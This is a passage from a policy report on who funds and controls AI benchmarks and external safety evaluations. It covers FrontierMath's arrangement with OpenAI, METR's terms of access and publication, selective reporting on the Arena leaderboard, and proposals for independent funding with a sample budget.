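Epoch AI then published the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them all. It could see every problem, and every solution except those to 50 problems that Epoch AI was still preparing. Epoch AI could test any company's model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else.

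Epoch AI also had a verbal promise from OpenAI not to train on the problems. Even if OpenAI kept this promise, it could check its own models' answers whenever it liked and see which kinds of mathematics they did poorly on, while its competitors could not.

Epoch AI's apology and its later explanation don't quite match. Fortune (2025) reported that Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologized and said the contract had prevented the organization from disclosing the funding earlier. Epoch AI later said that it needed permission to name OpenAI publicly, and had asked for it before the November launch, but that the contract never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. It accepted that it should have been more open with them.

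The hidden solutions were meant to let Epoch AI check scores independently, but they weren't ready when OpenAI announced o3's result. The Decoder reported that Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI had reported the score accurately but said Epoch AI could not vouch for it until testing the model on the hidden set.

A hidden set of 50 problems would probably reveal only a large advantage from seeing the solutions. If a model scores 25% on the 250 problems whose solutions OpenAI can see, then by the textbook formula its score on the hidden 50 would have to be about 13 points lower before chance became an unlikely explanation for the gap.

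After the dispute, Epoch AI promised to disclose industry funding and data access publicly, and to tell all future contributors about both before they took part. Its funding for mathematics tests also became more varied. Coefficient Giving gave it $70,000 to improve FrontierMath in March 2025, and Schmidt Sciences supported a pilot of the unsolved-problems collection that December. But OpenAI kept ownership of the original problems and remained a client in 2026, when Epoch AI audited FrontierMath's data for it and built a program to check solutions to the unsolved problems. The main changes were better disclosure and the hidden set.

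Epoch AI had approached several other possible funders before it made the agreement with OpenAI. The technology investor Nat Friedman had paid for an earlier pilot.

### METR: no lab money, but a lab's approval

METR has not accepted money from AI companies. Its funding comes from foundations such as Schmidt Sciences and the Packard Foundation, individuals at the trading firm Jane Street, pooled funds, and, to a small extent, a contract with the EU's AI Office. It now also turns down donations made or directed by employees of leading AI companies. In an earlier post, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, said METR was open to gifts from lab employees who were not senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of its funding.

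METR seems well funded. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) reports that METR raised $71 million in six months. That is about 70 times the estimated cost of timing experts on 50 new long tasks, though METR must also pay for its staff and other research.

METR still depends on the labs for access. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have let it use their models and given it free credits to run them. These credits can be valuable, given the cost of running a benchmark like MirrorCode. A lab that disliked METR's findings could stop providing credits or early access, and early access would be especially hard to replace.

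Outside evaluators may also need a lab's approval to publish their results. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post about it. METR had an informal understanding that the teams would check only for confidential information, but OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

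FrontierMath and the GPT-5.6 Sol test were independent in almost opposite ways:

| | FrontierMath's first 300 problems | METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Who paid? | OpenAI | METR's donors, with free model access from OpenAI |
| Who controls the questions? | OpenAI | METR |
| Who can see the answers? | OpenAI, except for 50 problems | METR, for its private tasks |
| Who ran the test? | OpenAI, for o3's first score | METR |
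| Could a lab block publication? | No, for tests that Epoch AI runs | Yes, for conclusions based on non-public information |

METR refused OpenAI's money but had less freedom to publish than Epoch AI, which accepted it. For someone comparing OpenAI's mathematics score with Google's, the main concern is who saw the answers. The right to block publication matters more for a claim that a model is safe, because readers can't tell whether the lab would have allowed an unfavorable result to be published.

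### Who approves what evaluators publish?

METR's terms vary by project. For its first Frontier Risk Report, prepared before it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to internal models and non-public evidence. According to METR, the companies could decide which of that evidence became public but had no editorial control.

The terms became a public dispute in the autumn of 2026, when labs began inviting evaluators to work inside their offices. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that these evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI agreed days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports, citing people familiar with the talks, that on October 5 both companies were still seeking strict control over publications. They worried that evaluators might take trade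 secrets to a competitor. Ideas included having lab employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators based at one lab from working at another at the same time.

Anthropic told Reuters that the description didn't fit all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods and conclusions. But it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI told Reuters that it removes confidential information but does not seek to approve the full text, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

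On October 15, Anthropic set out three levels of access for outside evaluators, according to Channel NewsAsia's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (2026). Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish. Those at the middle level get more information and can publish without permission, subject to redactions. METR has the top level and can publish on similar terms, which gives it more freedom than it had when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. But Anthropic still decides which organizations to invite and which level each one gets, so an evaluator hoping to move up has a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

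### Shared staff and donors

Some critics think the evaluators are too close to one another and to the labs. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organizations that published an open letter calling for "meaningfully independent" evaluators. Bak-Coleman argues that many of its members grew with money from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has spent heavily on AI risk, and that the same people have ties to several of them. For example, one METR board member was a founding adviser to Transluce, another evaluation group. The head of a third group, Guidelight, used to work at OpenAI and at Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds support METR.

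Funders and evaluators have similar links. Ajeya Cotra, who led Open Philanthropy's 2023 call for benchmarks, now works at METR. Such links make agreement among these groups less convincing than agreement among twelve unconnected organizations. They don't show that any particular result is wrong, and they are hard to avoid in a field with so few specialists.

Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* describes a more serious allegation by the Substack writer Kevin Bass, that Anthropic shares belonging to Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz help fund METR through the foundation Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving. Protos had not checked the claim. Moskovitz said the shares are entirely in his foundation and bring him no personal benefit, and Coefficient Giving's chief executive said the shares did not literally go to Coefficient Giving. METR's public list of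 supporters includes neither organization, but the list is incomplete.

Even if the money did take this route, that would not show that it influenced METR's findings. Epoch AI's connection to Coefficient Giving is easier to establish, because Epoch AI names Coefficient Giving as its main donor. Epoch AI also discloses that it invests some of its own funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, so it can profit when the industry it measures does well.

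## Should more benchmark research be funded outside the labs, and how?

Outside funders have already put tens of millions of dollars into benchmarks. People who want them to spend more give reasons that support different kinds of spending, and some of these reasons are much stronger than others.

### Nobody gets the full benefit of a shared test

Whoever builds a benchmark pays the whole cost, but regulators, customers, researchers and rival labs can all use the results. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, turn this into a simple economic model. Society as a whole would do best to choose the level of spending that maximizes

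V(B) − C(I)

where B is the benchmark's validity, V(B) is the total benefit of having it, and C(I) is the cost of an investment I. A private builder instead maximizes

αV(B) − C(I)

where α, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of the benefit that the builder keeps. The builder ignores the rest, so it stops spending too soon.

Nobody knows how large the shortfall is, but it could be severe. It depends on α, the share of a benchmark's benefit that its builder keeps, and Esposito and Zhang list the value of α as an open question. Suppose that a benchmark's total benefit doubles each time the spending on it quadruples. A builder will then spend only α² of the ideal amount. If each of five labs would keep 10% of the benefit, one of them might spend 1% of the ideal amount, and the other four would then gain too little from adding more. If the five pooled their money, they would keep 50% of the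 benefit and spend 25% of the ideal amount. That is far more than one lab would spend alone, but the labs would still be ignoring the half of the benefit that goes to everyone else.

In the model, anyone can use a benchmark for free. In practice, the owner of a private test can charge for the results, and companies such as Snorkel AI have found commercial reasons to pay for public tests. The shortage should therefore be smallest for tests of coding or finance, where customers want to know which AI model to buy, and largest for tests of dangerous abilities, because much of their benefit goes to people who will never buy anything from an AI company.

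### Labs choose which scores to publish

Esposito and Zhang also argue that a company gains by steering a benchmark toward tasks its own models do well. It can do this by choosing which abilities to include and dropping a test when the results become unfavorable, without altering any scores.

There is some direct evidence of selective reporting. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that the results for the company's Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks.

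The best-documented case involves the Arena leaderboard, then called Chatbot Arena. Users see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and a statistical model turns the votes into ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analyzed about 2 million of these comparisons and found that a lab could test several unreleased versions of a model and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4.

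Picking the best of several noisy scores inflates the result even if every version is equally good. If each rating has a standard error of 10 points, roughly that of the study's own submissions, the best of 27 identical versions will score about 20 points above its true rating on average. An error of that size could reorder the closely matched models at the top of the leaderboard.

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real leaderboard. Two identical copies of one model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. The first gap is well within the noise. The second is harder to attribute to chance, but part of it may reflect a real difference in quality, and a lab does nothing wrong by releasing its better version.

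LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many versions as the system had room for. It estimated that choosing the best of 50 versions adds only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the gain disappears as new votes come in. It also objected that the study's simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores between versions. That criticism is fair, because the study gives the simulated gain as about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another.

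LMArena's argument about the size of the statistical error is convincing. But new votes correct only the scores that a lab publishes, and readers never learn about the ones it withheld. Neither side is neutral, since LMArena was defending its own product and several of the study's authors work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

No AI lab ran LMArena's leaderboard, so independence isn't enough to stop selective reporting. A benchmark also needs rules against it. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score, barring withdrawals, and limiting each lab to a small number of private versions at a time, such as three. LMArena promised a weaker rule. If a lab tests more than 10 versions in parallel, LMArena will mark the released model's score as provisional until it has 2,000 new votes.

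*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a later study, suggests that labs' choices about which scores to report may have only a modest overall effect on how advanced their models look. If labs mainly reported tests that flattered their models, the models should look stronger on those tests than on others. The study compared nine benchmarks on which at least one leading lab had reported a score with ten on which none had. Models looked about two months more advanced on the reported benchmarks, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only 19 benchmarks, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect, and few of the tests concerned dangerous abilities. The result is still evidence against the idea that labs' published scores are mostly illusory.

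### Who can credibly say that a model is safe?

A tester's approval is stronger evidence that a model is safe when the tester has less to gain from giving it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of new models are unsafe, and that both a lab and an outside tester approve every safe one. The lab wants to release its models and gives itself the benefit of the doubt, so it also approves half of the unsafe ones. The outside tester approves only a tenth of them. In that case, 11% of the models the lab approves are unsafe, compared with 2.4% of those the outside tester approves.

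Labs can present their own results favorably. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that labs' reports on chemical and biological tests varied considerably in what they disclosed. Readers often needed more detail about elicitation to judge whether the scores reflected a model's full ability. Even the Frontier Model Forum, the leading labs' industry body, accepts that outside assessments can confirm safety claims and add independent methods and expertise.

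Labs sometimes report results that hurt them, as OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Outside testers can have incentives too. A group whose donors worry about AI risk may raise money more easily after an alarming result than a reassuring one. Outside funding also doesn't guarantee a credible verdict if the lab can block publication, as OpenAI could for some of METR's conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol.

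### Comparing one lab with another

Comparing labs requires results from the same test under similar conditions, and these are rare. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score, so nobody could see whether a second tester would get the same score.

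Different organizations often report different scores for the same model. The collection included 181 groups of results in which different organizations had reported the same measure for the same model, and in 94 of these the scores differed by more than 5%. Some of the differences may be due to chance or to different settings, but labs' own reports make it especially hard to tell. When a lab and an outsider had both tested a model on the same benchmark, the lab's report included none of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, and the outsiders' reports included only 16.6% of them on average.

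Reuel and colleagues found that labs were the only source for 15.1% of the results on agent benchmarks, compared with 0.8% on safety benchmarks. A second tester would therefore add the most on agent benchmarks, where the harness also affects scores the most.

This is a good argument for outside funding, but mainly for paying someone to run existing tests on every important model in the same way. That costs far less than building new tests. But if everyone relies on one common test, a flaw in it will distort every comparison.

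### Could new benchmarks speed up AI?

A benchmark for agents consists of realistic tasks with an automatic grader, which is also what a lab needs for reinforcement learning. A funder that pays for a hard public test of AI research might therefore help labs automate AI research. Benchmarks can also influence a field even when labs don't train on them directly. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) point out in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* that lasting benchmarks such as MMLU and Terminal-Bench defined what counted as progress and gave later researchers a plan to follow.

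Training on material that resembles a test can greatly raise scores. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model with different shares of Arena data. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but performance on other tasks improved little. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the gain on the real leaderboard could be smaller. Even so, the experiment is stronger evidence that training on test-like data distorts scores than evidence that it improves general capability.

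Keeping the tasks private prevents most of this, but it doesn't guarantee a good test. Dave and colleagues simulated an AI market in which companies invest in whatever they think will raise their scores. Private tests narrowed the gap between scores and customer satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. The simulated companies follow simple rules or take instructions from a language model, so Dave and colleagues offer the result as a hypothesis to study, not a prediction.

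Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. OpenAI could audit the SWE-bench tests because the tasks were public. Esposito and Zhang suggest keeping the live questions secret while publishing how the benchmark team wrote them, who checked them, how it tested for leaks and when it will retire them. A few outside reviewers could also see the questions under a confidentiality agreement.

The worry that benchmarks will speed up AI progress is serious for large public collections of agent tasks, especially when they come with software ready for training. It is much less serious for a private test with a few dozen tasks, because labs can already pay for far more training tasks than that, and a well-chosen safety test measures abilities they have little reason to sell. In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy asked for guidance on how to publish results without turning dangerous abilities into targets.

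### Labs have the models and many of the experts

An outside team can't test a model before release without the lab's permission, but governments could change this. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, welcomed draft EU rules on the access regulators can demand when they evaluate a general-purpose model. The draft covers the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), the systems it runs on, and every level of access the company gives its employees.

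Open Philanthropy also wanted research on ways to run an outside test without either side revealing its secrets. Cryptography or secure hardware could, in principle, prove that a lab had run the right test on the right model, while hiding the model from the tester and the questions from the lab. In 2025, Open Philanthropy thought that doing this for large models would take significant breakthroughs.

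Finding experts is less of an obstacle for outside teams than access. Writing a hard question takes knowledge of the subject, an understanding of how models fail and some skill in test design. Labs have plenty of people who understand how models fail, but most virologists and lawyers work elsewhere. Esposito and Zhang studied over 1,000 professionals doing AI training and evaluation work through a company called micro1. These professionals earned about 15% to 25% more per hour than in their main jobs, and those with the hardest tasks and scarcest qualifications earned 35% to 50% more. The figures suggest that outside teams can hire such people, though it would be expensive, but they come from a company that makes money from this kind of work.

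### Is money really the problem?

The best objection to simply spending more is that METR is well funded and has still struggled to make tasks that are hard enough. Esposito and Zhang, who favor public funding, agree that ten thousand less-expert evaluators can't replace a hundred excellent ones, because the larger group would mostly write questions that leading models can easily answer.

If the number of good test builders is roughly fixed for the next year or two, a large new fund might mainly raise their pay, and could even hire them away from more useful tests. Funders should therefore be selective. Money helps most when a particular expense has limited a project, as when MirrorCode went ahead without paying anyone to time its tasks. Over a longer period, funders can also pay to train more test builders, but this will only work if people expect the jobs to last.

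### Tests that are obsolete on arrival

Esposito and Zhang describe the aging of a benchmark with the formula

B(next period) = (1 − δ) × B(now) + A

where δ is the share of its validity that the benchmark loses in each period and A is what new tasks add. If 5% of the tasks stop being informative each month and nobody replaces them, 54% are still useful after one year and 29% after two. A grant that covers only construction therefore pays for something that starts losing value immediately. A grant that also covers replacement tasks can keep the test useful for much longer.

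The formula assumes a gradual decline, but some tests saturate all at once. GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest tier, and adding a few new problems each month would not have kept that tier useful. The objection therefore largely holds for mathematics and well-specified programming. It is weaker where models have improved slowly. On one of OpenAI's biological tests, for example, Astra did no better than its predecessor. A small pilot, as Burnham recommends, would also limit the loss.

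### Funders have interests too

Philanthropists, companies and governments all have their own aims for the tests they fund. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns of the risks of hidden tests run by private data companies such as Scale AI. Innovate UK's benchmark competition was meant to help British industry. Research on this question can also involve interested parties. Esposito and Zhang suggest that the market may underpay expert evaluators, using data from micro1, a company that supplies such evaluators and that this conclusion would suit.

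*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes standard protections. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties, and people would have to wait before moving between a lab and an auditor. Standard contracts would stop labs from shopping around for a lenient auditor. The paper also calls for an official body to supervise the auditors, like the one that oversees the accountants of US public companies. Several of its authors work for groups that could carry out such audits, including METR and Apollo Research, so they also have an interest in the proposal.

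No funder is neutral, but funders want different things. A donor worried about AI risk and a government trying to attract AI companies would probably err in opposite directions. If tests funded by each produce the same result, that result is more credible than it would be from one test alone. This is a reason to have several outside funders and to worry when one donor provides most of an organization's income.

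### Would the money do more elsewhere?

At TasteVal's hourly rate, the 1,100 hours that METR spent on its assessment inside Anthropic would cost about $131,000. A full safety benchmark might cost $2.8 million, enough for about 21 such assessments. This comparison understates the cost of an assessment, because it leaves out METR's overheads and the time Anthropic's staff spent helping. Even so, an inside assessment is probably the better use of money for a single decision at one lab that is willing to let assessors in.

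A benchmark is a better choice than sending assessors inside a company when people need the same measurement many times. Once it exists, a team can test a new model in days, without interviewing anyone. It also works on open-weight models from companies that would never let an assessor in. A funder can support both, but should ask of each benchmark proposal whether a few months of inside access would answer the question more cheaply.

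### Five ways to pay

The proposals differ mainly in who chooses the tests and whether the money lasts.

Open grants, like those from Open Philanthropy and Snorkel AI, are the quickest to start and let anyone with a good idea apply. But most grants end after a year or two, when the benchmark starts to need repairs.

Prizes pay only for success. Open Philanthropy was willing to fund planning for a bounty for anyone who beats the score that a company reports for its own model. Suppose a lab says its model scores 40% on a hacking test and argues that it is therefore safe to release. An outsider who gets 60% out of the same model has shown that the lab's tests missed some of its ability. If nobody wins, that may only mean that the prize was too small or that outsiders didn't have enough access. A public contest to bring out dangerous abilities would also need tight security.

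A standing institute could maintain tests for years. Esposito and Zhang want governments to fund institutes modeled on NIST, the US standards agency, and Britain's National Physical Laboratory, with legal protection from the companies whose models they test. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends making the UK's AI Security Institute an independent technical body, whose job would include advancing the science of evaluation and supporting outside assessments. It opposes turning the AI Security Institute into a regulator.

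Public agencies can also make testing compulsory. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework under which the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have to test leading models before release. The agency could not block a release, and a lab could release its model if the tests weren't finished by a deadline, so the requirement's effectiveness would depend on the agency's staff and tools. The institute suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors, since there are only about five leading labs. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors, partly because they don't want to rely entirely on governments to have the necessary expertise and speed.

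Two recent developments could help public agencies and private auditors. A US bill, summarized in the Office of Representative Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), would require large developers to undergo an independent compliance audit every year, which would create steady demand for good tests. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) offers guidance to outside evaluators and comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU.

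Finally, governments could make labs pay for testing without letting them choose the tester. ControlAI, a campaign group, suggests that a US AI safety institute raise money through fees on the companies it regulates, as the Food and Drug Administration does. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a pooled fund, run by an independent nonprofit, to select and pay the assessors. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* proposes splitting the costs, so that labs could pay for shared testing software and equipment, but only money from outside the industry could pay for deciding what "safe" and "tested" mean.

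| Method | Proposed or used by | Needs a new law? | Pays for upkeep? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open grants | Open Philanthropy, Snorkel AI | No | Only if the grant includes it | The money usually runs out within two years |
| Prizes | Open Philanthropy | No | No | Nobody winning proves little |
| Standing institute | Esposito and Zhang, Tony Blair Institute | Probably, to guarantee independence | Yes | Slow to set up, and may struggle to match labs' salaries |
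| Public agency | Framework examined by the Institute for Security and Technology | Yes, if testing is compulsory | Yes, while its budget lasts | Limited staff, and priorities that change with the government |
| Levy or pooled fund | ControlAI, Tech Policy Press | Yes, unless labs volunteer | Yes | Labs may seek influence over a fund they pay for |

A levy paid into an independent fund fits the economic argument best, because no lab can leave the others to pay. The levy could be small. If five labs each had $10 billion in annual revenue, a levy of 0.05% would raise $25 million per year, as much as Open Philanthropy gave in the first round of its benchmark program. But the Council on Foreign Relations points out that no institution has yet evaluated leading models at scale, so a large fund might not have enough capable organizations to pay. Grants can start now and help build those organizations,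 and a levy could later pay to keep their tests up to date.

### Terms for a grant

A funder can avoid many of the failures in earlier benchmarks by putting conditions in the contract:

- The team tells the public who is paying, and tells everyone who writes questions before they start. FrontierMath's contributors learned about OpenAI's role too late to object.
- No AI lab owns the questions or sees the answers. Independent reviewers can check them in confidence, and the team publishes everything when it retires the test.
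- At least one lab agrees in writing to provide new models before release, including a version that doesn't refuse dangerous questions. A funder can't force a lab to do this, but it can hold back most of the money until one agrees.
- The team publishes every official score, including those of versions that a lab decides not to release, and limits how many versions each lab can submit. Without this rule, the private testing on Arena could happen again.
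- The budget includes repairs and new questions, and the contract states when the team will stop using the test.
- A lab or government agency names the decision that the test will inform, and says in advance what it will do after a high, low or unclear result.

The last condition is the hardest to meet and probably the most useful. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* similarly recommends that labs publish in advance examples of results that would mean a model is riskier than expected. If no lab or agency will say how it would use a safety test, the funder should probably spend the money on something else.

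The AI Evaluator Forum has set minimum conditions for evaluators. According to Dave and colleagues, these cover access to models, pay that depends on the outcome, and when evaluators should withdraw because of a conflict of interest. A grant could adopt the same conditions.

### A sample budget

An outside funder could, for example, support a test of whether a model could help an expert create a new biological threat. OpenAI's tests of this ability still had room for higher scores in September 2026. As in those tests, models would predict the results of harmless, unpublished laboratory experiments. The results would inform the decision about whether a lab must treat a new model as having reached the lab's higher biological threshold.

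The budget assumes 80 problems, six months of building and 18 months of use. It assumes experts cost $160 per hour, about a third more than TasteVal paid, to allow for recruitment and scarcer skills. The other prices and quantities are also assumptions.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Unpublished experimental results | 80 at $5,000 each | $400,000 |
| Writing the problems | 20 hours each | $256,000 |
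| Independent review | 10 hours each | $128,000 |
| Human comparison | Three experts per problem, 8 hours each | $307,000 |
| Engineers | Two during construction, then one, at $250,000 per year | $625,000 |
| Running 12 models | Five attempts per problem at $20 each | $96,000 |
| Replacement problems | Two per month for 18 months, with all the steps above except engineering and model runs | $491,000 |
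| Security, outside audit and retirement | Fixed sum | $150,000 |
| Contingency | 15% | $368,000 |
| **Total** | | **$2,821,000** |

This is near the top of what Open Philanthropy expected to pay per grant in its first call. Excluding contingency, about a third of the money pays for replacement problems and the engineer who keeps the test running after launch, which a grant for construction alone would not cover. Running the models takes only about 4%, so the team would have little reason to accept free credits from the labs it is testing.

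The cost of the experiments is the least certain figure. If each one cost $20,000 instead of $5,000, the total would rise to about $4.8 million, still within the 2025 call's limit of $5 million per grant.

Eighty problems also give only a rough score. By the standard formula, a model that scores 50% has a margin of error of about 11 points, so the test could show that the model was below a 65% threshold but not that it was below a 55% threshold. Asking for several predictions about each experiment would reduce the error somewhat, at little extra cost.

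The funder can start with ten pilot problems, which would cost about $98,000 for the data, writing and review. If the best models already match specialists on those, the funder can stop and keep the other 97% of the budget.
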